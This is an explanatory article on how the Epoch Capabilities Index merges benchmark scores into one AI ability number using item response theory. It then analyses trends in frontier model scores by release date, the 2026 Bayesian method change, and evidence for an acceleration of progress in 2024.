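# Trends in AI ability scores over release date and training compute

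## How benchmark scores become one ability number

An ability score is a number that sums up how well an AI model does across many different tests. Researchers compute these scores for hundreds of models, plot them against release date or the computing power used in training, and fit lines through the points. They use the lines to measure how fast AI is improving and to estimate when it will reach levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. The best-known scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI publishes and updates. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

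*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapted a technique that exam boards use to compare students who took different exams.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The 2025 paper includes some models trained with about 10^23 FLOP and some with more than 10^26. A reasoning model is one trained, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers), to write out long working before it answers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Time horizon is a separate measure from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. Researchers sometimes convert ability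 scores into time horizons to make the scores more concrete.

### Why a single benchmark cannot show a long trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored from 0% to 100%. A single benchmark usually can't track progress for more than a few years, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right and their scores stop rising. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years.

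The same problem exists at the bottom of a benchmark's range. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which OpenAI's original GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 is much better. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both come close to a perfect score on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A benchmark separates models only while they score in the middle of its range, and models now improve so quickly that they do not stay there long.

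Joining several benchmarks into one scale is hard because models from different years share few tests. The 2025 paper covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which makes 6,802 possible pairings. Ho and colleagues had scores for 1,324 of them, so about four in five were missing. A plain average of each model's available scores would be misleading, since a model tested only on easy benchmarks would seem more capable than it is.

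### The equation

Item response theory, the technique from educational testing, deals with the empty cells by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The probability is close to 1 for someone far above that level and close to 0 for someone far below it.

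Ho and colleagues applied the same curve to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's ability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model is expected to score 50%. The slope α reflects how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small increase in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

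The method uses average scores because many benchmarks have no public question-by-question results, and the aim was to include as many benchmarks as possible. The drawback is that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would make its questions count twice as much. A question-level model would not have this flaw.

Suppose a model scores 20% on a benchmark with a slope of 5. Since σ(−1.39) is about 20%, the model's ability is 1.39 / 5, or about 0.28 units, below the benchmark's difficulty. If a successor gains 0.55 units, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, its ability is 0.27 units above the difficulty and its score is σ(5 × 0.27), or about 80%. A second gain of 0.55 units raises the score only to 98%, and a third to 99.9%. Ability rises by the same amount each time, but on this benchmark alone progress would seem to have nearly stopped. On a benchmark with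 a slope of 2, the first gain would have raised the score from 20% to just 43%.

### Fitting the numbers

The scores came from Epoch AI's collection. Epoch ran some of the tests itself with a consistent set-up and took the rest from outside sources, whose set-ups differ. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models give little information about how one benchmark relates to another. Their main analysis also leaves out models from before 2023, for which data are very sparse.

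The fit then estimates an ability for each of the 179 models and a difficulty and a slope for each of the 38 benchmarks, 255 numbers in all. A computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. For each of the 1,324 pairs, it squares the gap between the score the equation predicts and the real score, then adds up the squares. It adjusts the 255 numbers together to make that total as small as possible. The whole fit takes a few seconds.

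The total also includes a small penalty for large values. Without one, a model with perfect marks on every test it took would drift off towards infinite ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* contains the full expression for the least-squares version of the index:

sum of (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × (sum of every C², D² and α²)

With M = 179 models and B = 38 benchmarks, the divisor is 253, so the penalty is small.

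Models that never took the same test can be compared through benchmarks and models that link them. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a newer one scores 92% on it and 50% on a hard benchmark. If both benchmarks have a slope of 5, the newer model is about half a unit above the old one, and the hard benchmark is about half a unit harder than the easy one. If a third model took only the hard benchmark and scored 92%, it is about half a unit above the second model and a full unit above the first. The real fit uses hundreds of these overlapping chains at once and also estimates the slopes. The links are weakest at the hard end because few models have done well on the newest benchmarks yet, and Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for those benchmarks are probably somewhat too high.

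The scores don't determine where zero lies or how big a unit is. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, because only the gaps between ability and difficulty matter. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. A model with an ability of 0 should then score 50% on WinoGrande, and a model with an ability of 1 should score 73%. Abilities on this scale are in Rosetta units, named after the paper's title. The estimates changed very little when the researchers used other benchmarks instead.

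The fitted equation accounts for about 86% of the variation in the scores, which is good for something that gives each model only one number. (Ho and colleagues are frank that no single number really captures what a model can do. They wanted to see how far the simplest version would go.)

The fit uses neither release date nor training compute, so shuffling the release dates of all 179 models would not change their ability scores. A trend in the scores against date or compute is therefore a finding about the models and their test results, whereas a time term in the equation could have produced a steady rise over the years by itself. How straight the trend looks still depends on treating every unit of ability as an equal step.

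### The ECI scale

An ability of 2.65 means little on its own, so Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale for publication. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and these two values determine every other score. Like chess ratings, the scores have no maximum.

The conversion from Rosetta units follows from the same two models. Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 units and GPT-5 at 2.65. The gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one unit is 20/0.84, or about 24 points:

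ECI ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81)

WinoGrande's difficulty, the zero of the original scale, comes out at about 87. The conversion is approximate for any model other than the two anchors, because Epoch has since added data and fitted the numbers again. It still works well:

| Model | Rosetta units | Converted to ECI points | ECI in a 2026 table from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
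| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

Slopes convert by division instead, so a slope of 5 per Rosetta unit is 0.21 per ECI point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the same slope for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which equals the 0.55 Rosetta units in the example above. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of 0.08, so the same increase takes about 35 points.

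Epoch AI chose to anchor the index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, 20 points apart. A figure such as "14 points a year" therefore has no meaning on its own. As Epoch AI points out, it becomes informative when compared with the slope in another period.

The index now uses much more data than the 2025 paper did. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and puts the number of models with scores at 264. Epoch also now corrects the raw scores before fitting. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, so Epoch rescales the results to make 25% count as zero. When a benchmark has known errors, Epoch treats the best achievable score as full marks. It does this for the first version of FrontierMath, where 43% of the problems in the main part turned out to be faulty. If a model has results at several settings, such as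 different amounts of thinking time, Epoch uses the highest. Epoch fits all the scores together, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when new data arrive about other models.

### What the uncertainty intervals mean

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval with each score, and the widths vary a lot. In the table it published in 2026, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, with an interval from 148.6 to 150.8. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. For LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in February 2023, the interval runs from 85.6 to 103.4, a spread of nearly 18 points.

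Older models have wide intervals partly because they have fewer useful results. A score near 0% or 100% fits a broad range of abilities. Using a simplified version of the curves, the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would put a model's ECI at 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176 ± 4.

The other part of the explanation is the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no interval because Epoch sets their values. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two. Any error in the estimated distance between them is multiplied for models that lie far outside their range, which affects the newest models as well as the oldest. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, nearly three times as wide as GPT-5.1's.

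In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues drew each error bar by moving one model's ability away from its best-fit value until the total error of the fit had grown by 5%. The bars show how tightly the data constrain a score, but they don't give the probability that the true score lies within them.

### The change to a Bayesian model

In November 2026 Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one but kept the core equation. Álvarez and Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to be able to compare models directly.

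A least-squares fit produces one best value for each number, so the intervals need a separate procedure. Epoch still uses this older approach to estimate ability for its subject scores in mathematics and coding. To get the intervals, it repeatedly draws random samples from a model's results, refits the ability and measures how much the estimate varies. The Bayesian fit starts from wide, flat assumptions about ability and difficulty and produces thousands of complete sets of values that are plausible given the data. A model's published ECI is its average across those sets, and the interval contains the middle 90% of its values. Since each set includes every model, Epoch can count how often one model scores higher than another, which is a better test than checking whether their intervals overlap.

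The new Bayesian fit also weighs a miss according to the expected score, whereas least squares counts a miss of five percentage points the same at any score. It gives each benchmark its own noise level, s, and takes the typical miss to be 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score. If s is 0.1, the typical miss is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%. Small differences near the top of a benchmark therefore carry more weight than before. Epoch also tightened its entry rule, and a model now needs at least four corrected scores between 10% and 90%.

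That extra weight near the ceiling makes the handling of perfect scores matter. The probability distribution that Epoch uses cannot handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes a perfect score to 99.9% before fitting. This cut-off is a convention, and Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on it. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the curve reaches 99% at about 22 points above the difficulty and 99.9% at about 33, a gap of 11 points between the two possible cut-offs. The real effect should be much smaller, because the full fit allows for noise and also weighs the model's other scores.

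It is hard to tell from the published scores alone whether the switch changed them. Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, when the model took first place. If its score is different today, the change could come from the new method or from new benchmark results, which Epoch adds continually. The anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, stayed at 130 and 150, so the switch could not change the pace between them. It could change the slope before and after them, though neither of Álvarez and Barry's reasons for the switch concerns the trend. All the slopes in the 2025 paper were calculated from least-squares scores.

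## How fast the best models improve by release date

To measure the speed of progress, researchers keep only the models that scored higher on ability than every earlier model. They then plot these models' scores against release date and fit a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The slope of the line is the yearly gain.

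Trend lines for the best models leave out models that didn't set a record, because companies release many small, cheap models alongside their best ones. In July 2026, the new models in Epoch AI's table scored from 145 (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) to 162 (Claude Opus 5), and none set a record. A trend line fitted to all models would partly measure how many small models companies released each year.

Luck can determine which models set records. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by just 0.3 points, and the 90% interval for its score is 148.9 to 152.5, so slightly different test results would have kept it off the list of record-setters. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 169, and Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that Astra is more capable. Models with lucky scores are more likely to set records, so frontier scores are probably a little too high. This should raise the whole trend line more than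 it changes the slope.

### The 2025 estimate

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability scores rose by 0.55 Rosetta units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). One unit equals 23.8 ECI points, so this is about 13 ECI points a year (roughly 11 to 16).

To make the slope more concrete, the paper relates ability to METR's time horizon. Across the models with both numbers, the best fit was

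time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Epoch AI's rule of thumb from the time of the index's launch is that a gain of 5 ECI points went with about one doubling. At 13 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four and a half months.

The slope can also be used to convert gaps between models into time. The ten best models in the paper, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. At 0.55 units a year, that is a little over four months of progress.

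### Epoch's two lines

The 2025 line has the same slope before and after September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI's newer estimate, which uses scores as of 1 September 2026, fits reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. The frontier rose by 14.2 points a year for reasoning models, or about one point every 26 days, and by 6.4 points a year for non-reasoning models.

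These are the 13 models on the faster line, with the distance of each from the line on its release date:

| Model | Release | ECI | Points above or below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | −0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | −0.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | −0.1 |
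| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |

The line fits closely. Over 21 months, the best score rose 26 points, and no record-setting model scored much more than 2 points above or below the line. OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting models.

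The slower line covers ten record-setters, meaning models that beat every earlier *non-reasoning* model, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. These models scatter more. GPT-4 is about 3 points above the line, and the next record-setter, Claude 3 Opus, is nearly 3 points below it. Half of the ten scored lower than an earlier reasoning model. For example, the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4 points less than o1-mini, which was released twelve days earlier.

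Epoch classes every model released up to and including GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning. This wrongly puts GPT-4.1, which doesn't write out long working, in the reasoning group. The error doesn't change the records, because GPT-4.1's score of 137.5 would not have set one in either group.

The 2025 estimate of 13 points a year and the 2026 estimate of 14 are not quite the same result, and their agreement is partly luck. When the reasoning line started in mid-September 2024, it was nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line. A single line fitted to the whole period includes that jump, so it is steeper than the average of the two slopes. Fitted to the 11 models in Epoch's table that set overall records from GPT-4 to GPT-5, one line rises by about 12 points a year. Whether the slope really changed in 2024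 needs a separate test, and the non-reasoning slope of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, the only model on that line from 2023.

### How Epoch builds the prediction interval

Epoch surrounds each line with a band that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. The band has to allow for errors in the scores and for models that fall above or below the line even when their scores are accurate.

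Epoch starts from 500 alternative versions of the ECI scores, which it gets by resampling the data. In each version it works out again which models set records, fits a new line through them, and measures how far they typically fall from it. Each version then gives its own forecast for a future date, a bell-shaped curve centred on that version's line. Epoch averages the 500 curves:

chance that the next record-setter scores below x at date t = average over the 500 versions of F((x − a − b × t) / s)

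a and b are the intercept and slope of the line in one version, and s is the typical distance of its points from the line. F is the cumulative Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve because s is estimated from only a few models. The band runs from the score where this average reaches 5% to the score where it reaches 95%.

Most of the width of Epoch's band in mid-November 2026 comes from uncertain scores. The models in the table above are typically about 1.2 points from the line. With 13 models, that scatter alone would give a band about 4 points wide, but Epoch's band is 6 points wide in mid-2025 and nearly 10 by mid-November 2026. GPT-5 stays at 150 in every version, so the 500 lines pass close to each other in the summer of 2025 and spread apart afterwards.

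The band is also wider above the line than below it. For 12 November 2026, the line gives 168.0 and the band runs from 164.5 to 174.1, which is 3.5 points below the line and 6.1 above. This is probably because the intervals of several recent models extend further up than down. The interval for GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, extends 2.5 points below its score and 3.4 above.

The formula treats the line in each version as exact, although 13 scattered points can't determine a slope perfectly. For November 2026, the textbook correction would widen the part of the band due to scatter from about 2.1 to 2.5 points on either side. The band also leaves out a larger source of uncertainty, the possibility that the trend itself will change.

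### Testing the line on newer models

The trend line was fitted to models up to Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, so every record score since then is a fair test of the line. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

| Model | Line at release | 90% band | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 166 at first, later 169 |
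| Claude Fable 5.2 | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 168.2 | 164.6 to 174.3 | roughly level with Fable 5.2 |

All three are above the line. Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above it, at the top edge of the band. The line reaches Fable 5.2's score of 174 in April 2027, about five months after the model's release.

The 2025 paper's line gives nearly the same forecast. Ho and colleagues extended it to about 4.4 units in October 2028. Working back from there at 0.55 units a year gives about 3.35 units, or 167 ECI points, for mid-November 2026. This line was a year older than Epoch's and based on different data, but it was too low by a similar amount.

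The misses are hard to interpret unless the scores and the line are on the same scale, and Epoch's regular refits moved the top of the scale during the autumn. When Astra took first place, Lee reported 166 for it and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166. These changes more likely came from new benchmark results than from the new Bayesian scoring, which Epoch announced only in November.

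Astra's first score, 166, is the closest in time to the data used to fit the line, and it is less than a point above the forecast. Its later score, 169, is nearly 4 points above the forecast, but Fable 5.1's score also rose by 2 points over the same weeks. If the June models' scores rose too, refitting the line would move it up. Some of Astra's lead over the trend is therefore probably due to a shift in the scale.

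Fable 5.2's score comes from the newer Bayesian method, while the line is based on the older least-squares scores. The two sets of scores should be close, because Epoch AI kept the same two anchors, and Bogaart and colleagues report that switching methods moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. Still, 1 point is enough to put Fable 5.2 clearly inside or outside the band. Its score is high for its date, but we can't tell from the data whether it exceeded the 90% limit.

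Comparing the November scores with each other avoids the problem. Fable 5.2 scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra and came out about ten weeks later, and the trend line would have risen by less than 3 points in that time. Fable 5.2's score is less likely to be a quirk of one model because GPT-6.2 Astra ties with it at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). On Artificial Analysis' separate index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra and ranks second to Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

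Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch write that Fable 5.2 scored higher than the reasoning trend before Astra would have predicted. They mention the debate over whether AI is now speeding up AI research, but call the score "just one data point". Earlier scores support this caution. In December 2024, o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini had three months earlier, a bigger jump than Fable 5.2's. The next model to set a record, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came more than three months later, added 2 points and landed slightly below the trend line.

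Adding Astra (169) and Fable 5.2 (174) to the 13 earlier models raises the slope from 14 to about 16 points a year. The scores come from different versions of the scale, so this is only a rough estimate of the slope a new fit would give.

### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data. They fitted a line to the models that had set records by the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The actual frontier ended up higher. Every model that advanced it after October 2024 was a reasoning model, such as o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a line through earlier models could not account for them. They deliberately chose the September cutoff because it was about the worst possible time to make a forecast.

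The shortfall they describe as slight looks much larger with Epoch's 2026 numbers. The non-reasoning line, extended to August 2025, reaches about 138, and GPT-5 scored 150. The gap of nearly 12 points equals almost two years of progress at the old rate. Epoch's line also has an advantage over a real forecast from September 2024, because it includes models released up to February 2025.

A prediction interval around the non-reasoning line would not have stayed reliable for long. The top of the 90% interval in mid-December 2024 is about 139, and o1 scored 142.7 that month. The interval accounts for noisy scores and ordinary scatter, but not for a new kind of model like o1. Forecasts from the current line carry the same risk, and future scores could be higher or lower than predicted.

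### What the slope measures

The slope measures how fast the best score among public models rises, regardless of what the models cost to run. Five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models are "Pro" versions, which spend extra computing power on each answer. Cheaper models can improve a great deal without affecting the slope, because only record scores count. For example, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on its index at about 15% of the cost per task.

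Models that companies keep for internal use are missing too, and the release date is sometimes debatable. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. At 14 points a year, the gap between those dates corresponds to half a point, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. A longer delay between finishing a model and releasing it would matter more. If delays grew steadily, the best public models would improve more slowly than the best models companies had internally.

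The line also doesn't explain why scores rise, because training compute, algorithms, data and spending have all changed over the same years and a regression on release date can't separate their effects. Ho and colleagues point out that their forecast doesn't account for these drivers. The line could flatten if companies can't keep increasing training compute as quickly, or steepen if AI systems take over more of the research. A score above the trend, such as Fable 5.2's, would be consistent with AI systems doing more of the research, but also with a large training run or chance.

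Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain on the ECI to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the score. Companies can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates the scores.

Epoch's tests on its own office work give some idea of the difference. In October it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, such as making graphics, building data tools and writing short research reports. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for first, but Mantell and Stewart report that no model could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but worse at tasks that needed broader judgement, such as designing an informative experiment. The record on the index rose by 5 points in November. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on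 real Epoch tasks, and none of them met the standard for an employee.

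## Whether progress sped up in 2024

The best AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before. The evidence for this is fairly good, and scores from 2026 have strengthened it. The start date and cause of the change are much less clear, because few models set records before 2024 and several things about AI training changed that year.

### Fitting a line with a break

To test for a speed-up, researchers compare a single straight line with a line that changes slope once. The two parts of the second line meet at the breakpoint, so the line can bend but not jump:

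ability = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the release date and T is the breakpoint. The slope is b before T and b + c after it. Ordinary least squares gives the best a, b and c for any T. Because T is not known in advance, a computer fits the line for many possible dates and keeps the date with the smallest total squared error.

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because it becomes a straight line when c is 0. A fair comparison has to charge it for the extra flexibility. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both do this:

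AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

RSS is the total squared error, n is the number of models and k is the number of values the fit estimates. Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. k is 2 for the straight line and 4 for the bent line (a, b, c and T). With 17 models, each extra value adds 2 points to AIC and 2.8 points to BIC.

If one line's AIC is lower than the other's by d, the evidence favours it by a factor of exp(d/2), called the evidence ratio. The same formula applied to BIC gives an approximate Bayes factor. If the Bayes factor is 5, someone who thought the two lines equally likely should now consider the one with the lower BIC five times as likely as the other.

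### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues ran this test in their 2025 paper and found a break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 Rosetta units a year before the break and 0.689 a year after it, or about 8 and 16 ECI points. The second slope is 1.95 times the first, just short of the ratio of 2 they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

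Epoch AI later ran a fuller version of this analysis on the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set records. Epoch tried 5,000 breakpoints, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the dates, and the best fit was at 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it.

The bent line has an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for the straight line, which gives an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favor of the bent line. The BIC scores are 47.0 and 50.4, which give a Bayes factor of 5.7. Someone who started at even odds should therefore be about 85% confident in the bent line. But the straight line also fits well, explaining 94% of the variation in the record scores, compared with 97% for the bent line.

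To measure the uncertainty, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from the data, worked out the record-setters again and refitted the line. The 90% intervals are wide:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (ECI points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (ECI points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

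Epoch also resampled the 17 record-setters 2,000 times. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

These figures probably overstate the case somewhat. AIC and BIC penalize the breakpoint as if it were an ordinary parameter, although searching 5,000 dates can find the one where random scatter looks most like a bend. AIC also penalizes extra parameters too little in small samples, and the standard correction would cut the evidence ratio from 13.5 to 4 or less. The resampling also makes a flexible line look better than it should, because 17 random draws from 17 models contain repeats and only about 11 different models on average.

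The early data are the weakest. Only six of the record-setters came out before the break: Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scores 104, with an interval from 82 to 110. It lies about 6 points below the fitted line, and GPT-3.5 lies more than 6 points above it. The five models from before 2024 account for over three-quarters of the error that remains after the fit. Epoch AI warns readers to be careful with scores from before 2023, but reports that leaving them out doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

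The analysis also seems to have the wrong date for one entry. It gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024, but Epoch AI's newer table scores the May version at 127.2 and the September version at 132.7. The analysis therefore probably credited a September result to May. Replacing this entry with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the list of record-setting models moves the best breakpoint later by only a few weeks.

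### How often the method finds a break that isn't there

Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They generated ability scores for hundreds of simulated models over a decade. The scores rose steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and faster after it, while the simulated benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. They simulated each model's results on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only results in the middle of the range, for example between 5% and 95%. They then estimated the models' abilities from these results alone and looked for a break in the trend.

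With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months when every model sped up. It took longer when only a quarter of the models did. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold or eightfold speed-up was hardly any easier to detect than a doubling.

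The method also found accelerations in data that had none. Its false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period. If the method always catches a real doubling, an alarm at the average false alarm rate should multiply the odds of a speed-up by only about 2.6 (1/0.38). Someone who started at even odds would end up about 72% confident that progress had sped up. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations, which other evidence should confirm.

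### Did reasoning models cause it?

Epoch's 90% interval for the break in the trend ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September. Taken literally, the result means that progress sped up before the public had any reasoning models, so the dates don't fit the obvious explanation that these models caused the speed-up.

The interval is valid only if the trend changed slope without jumping. o1-mini scored 136.6 on Epoch AI's newer scale, nearly 7 points more than the previous record-holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fitted line with no jump has to steepen earlier to reach that score. Separate lines fitted to the nine record-setters before September 2024 and the eight after it have slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of almost 5 points between them. The lines would cross in October 2023 if extended backwards, about 11 months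 before the first reasoning model. A sudden change in September 2024 could therefore produce an estimated breakpoint in the spring.

Even so, reasoning models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because progress among non-reasoning models sped up too. The highest score among these models rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the less than 11 months from there to GPT-4.5. Some of this contrast may arise because GPT-4's estimated score is too high. But even if its true score was at the bottom of its 90% interval, the highest score would have risen by about 6 points a year before April 2024 and 11 points a year afterward.

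Companies may have begun to use more reinforcement learning before they released models that write out long chains of reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering for its time. Another commenter wonders whether cleaner training data contributed. The discussion contains no direct evidence for either idea, but both would fit a change that started in the spring and grew in the autumn.

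### A bend, a jump or a curve

Epoch compared the bent line only with a straight one. It left smooth exponential growth for later work, and Epoch AI also notes that real accelerations "might be more continuous" than a single break. Fitting other shapes to the same 17 scores shows how little the data can separate them. The table also extends each shape to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points:

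| Shape | k | AIC | BIC | Forecast for June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 157 |
| Bend on 8 April 2024 (Epoch's best fit) | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 163 |
| Bend on 12 September 2024 | 3 | 44.0 | 46.5 | 164 |
| Jump on 12 September 2024, same slope before and after | 3 | 44.2 | 46.7 | 156 |
| Jump and new slope on 12 September 2024 | 4 | 43.0 | 46.3 | 161 |
| Smooth acceleration (a quadratic curve) | 3 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 163 |

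A bend in September, on the day the first reasoning models were released, fits almost as well as a bend in April. So does a one-off jump of 7 points with no lasting change in speed. The shapes with a September date have an advantage because k does not count the date as a fitted parameter. Counting it would add 2 to their AIC and 2.8 to their BIC. They would still be within about 3 points of the April bend on both measures, which is too small a difference to choose between them confidently.

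Gaps between records make it hard to tell whether progress followed a smooth curve, a sharp bend or a jump, because these differ mainly in what they imply for the months around the change. Only GPT-4 set a record between March 2022 and February 2024, and the three models that set records between 9 April and 24 May 2024 are too close together to show the shape of the change. Ordinary scatter in the early data is also several points wide, about as large as the jump itself.

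Later scores help answer this question more than any refinement of the statistics. By June 2026 the record was 5 to 7 points above the forecasts that assumed a straight line or a one-off jump. A one-off jump alone can't explain this, so the speed-up must have lasted. The other four forecasts were all within 2 points of Claude Fable 5's score, so we can't tell from them whether the change was sudden or gradual.

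### Eight curves on four measures

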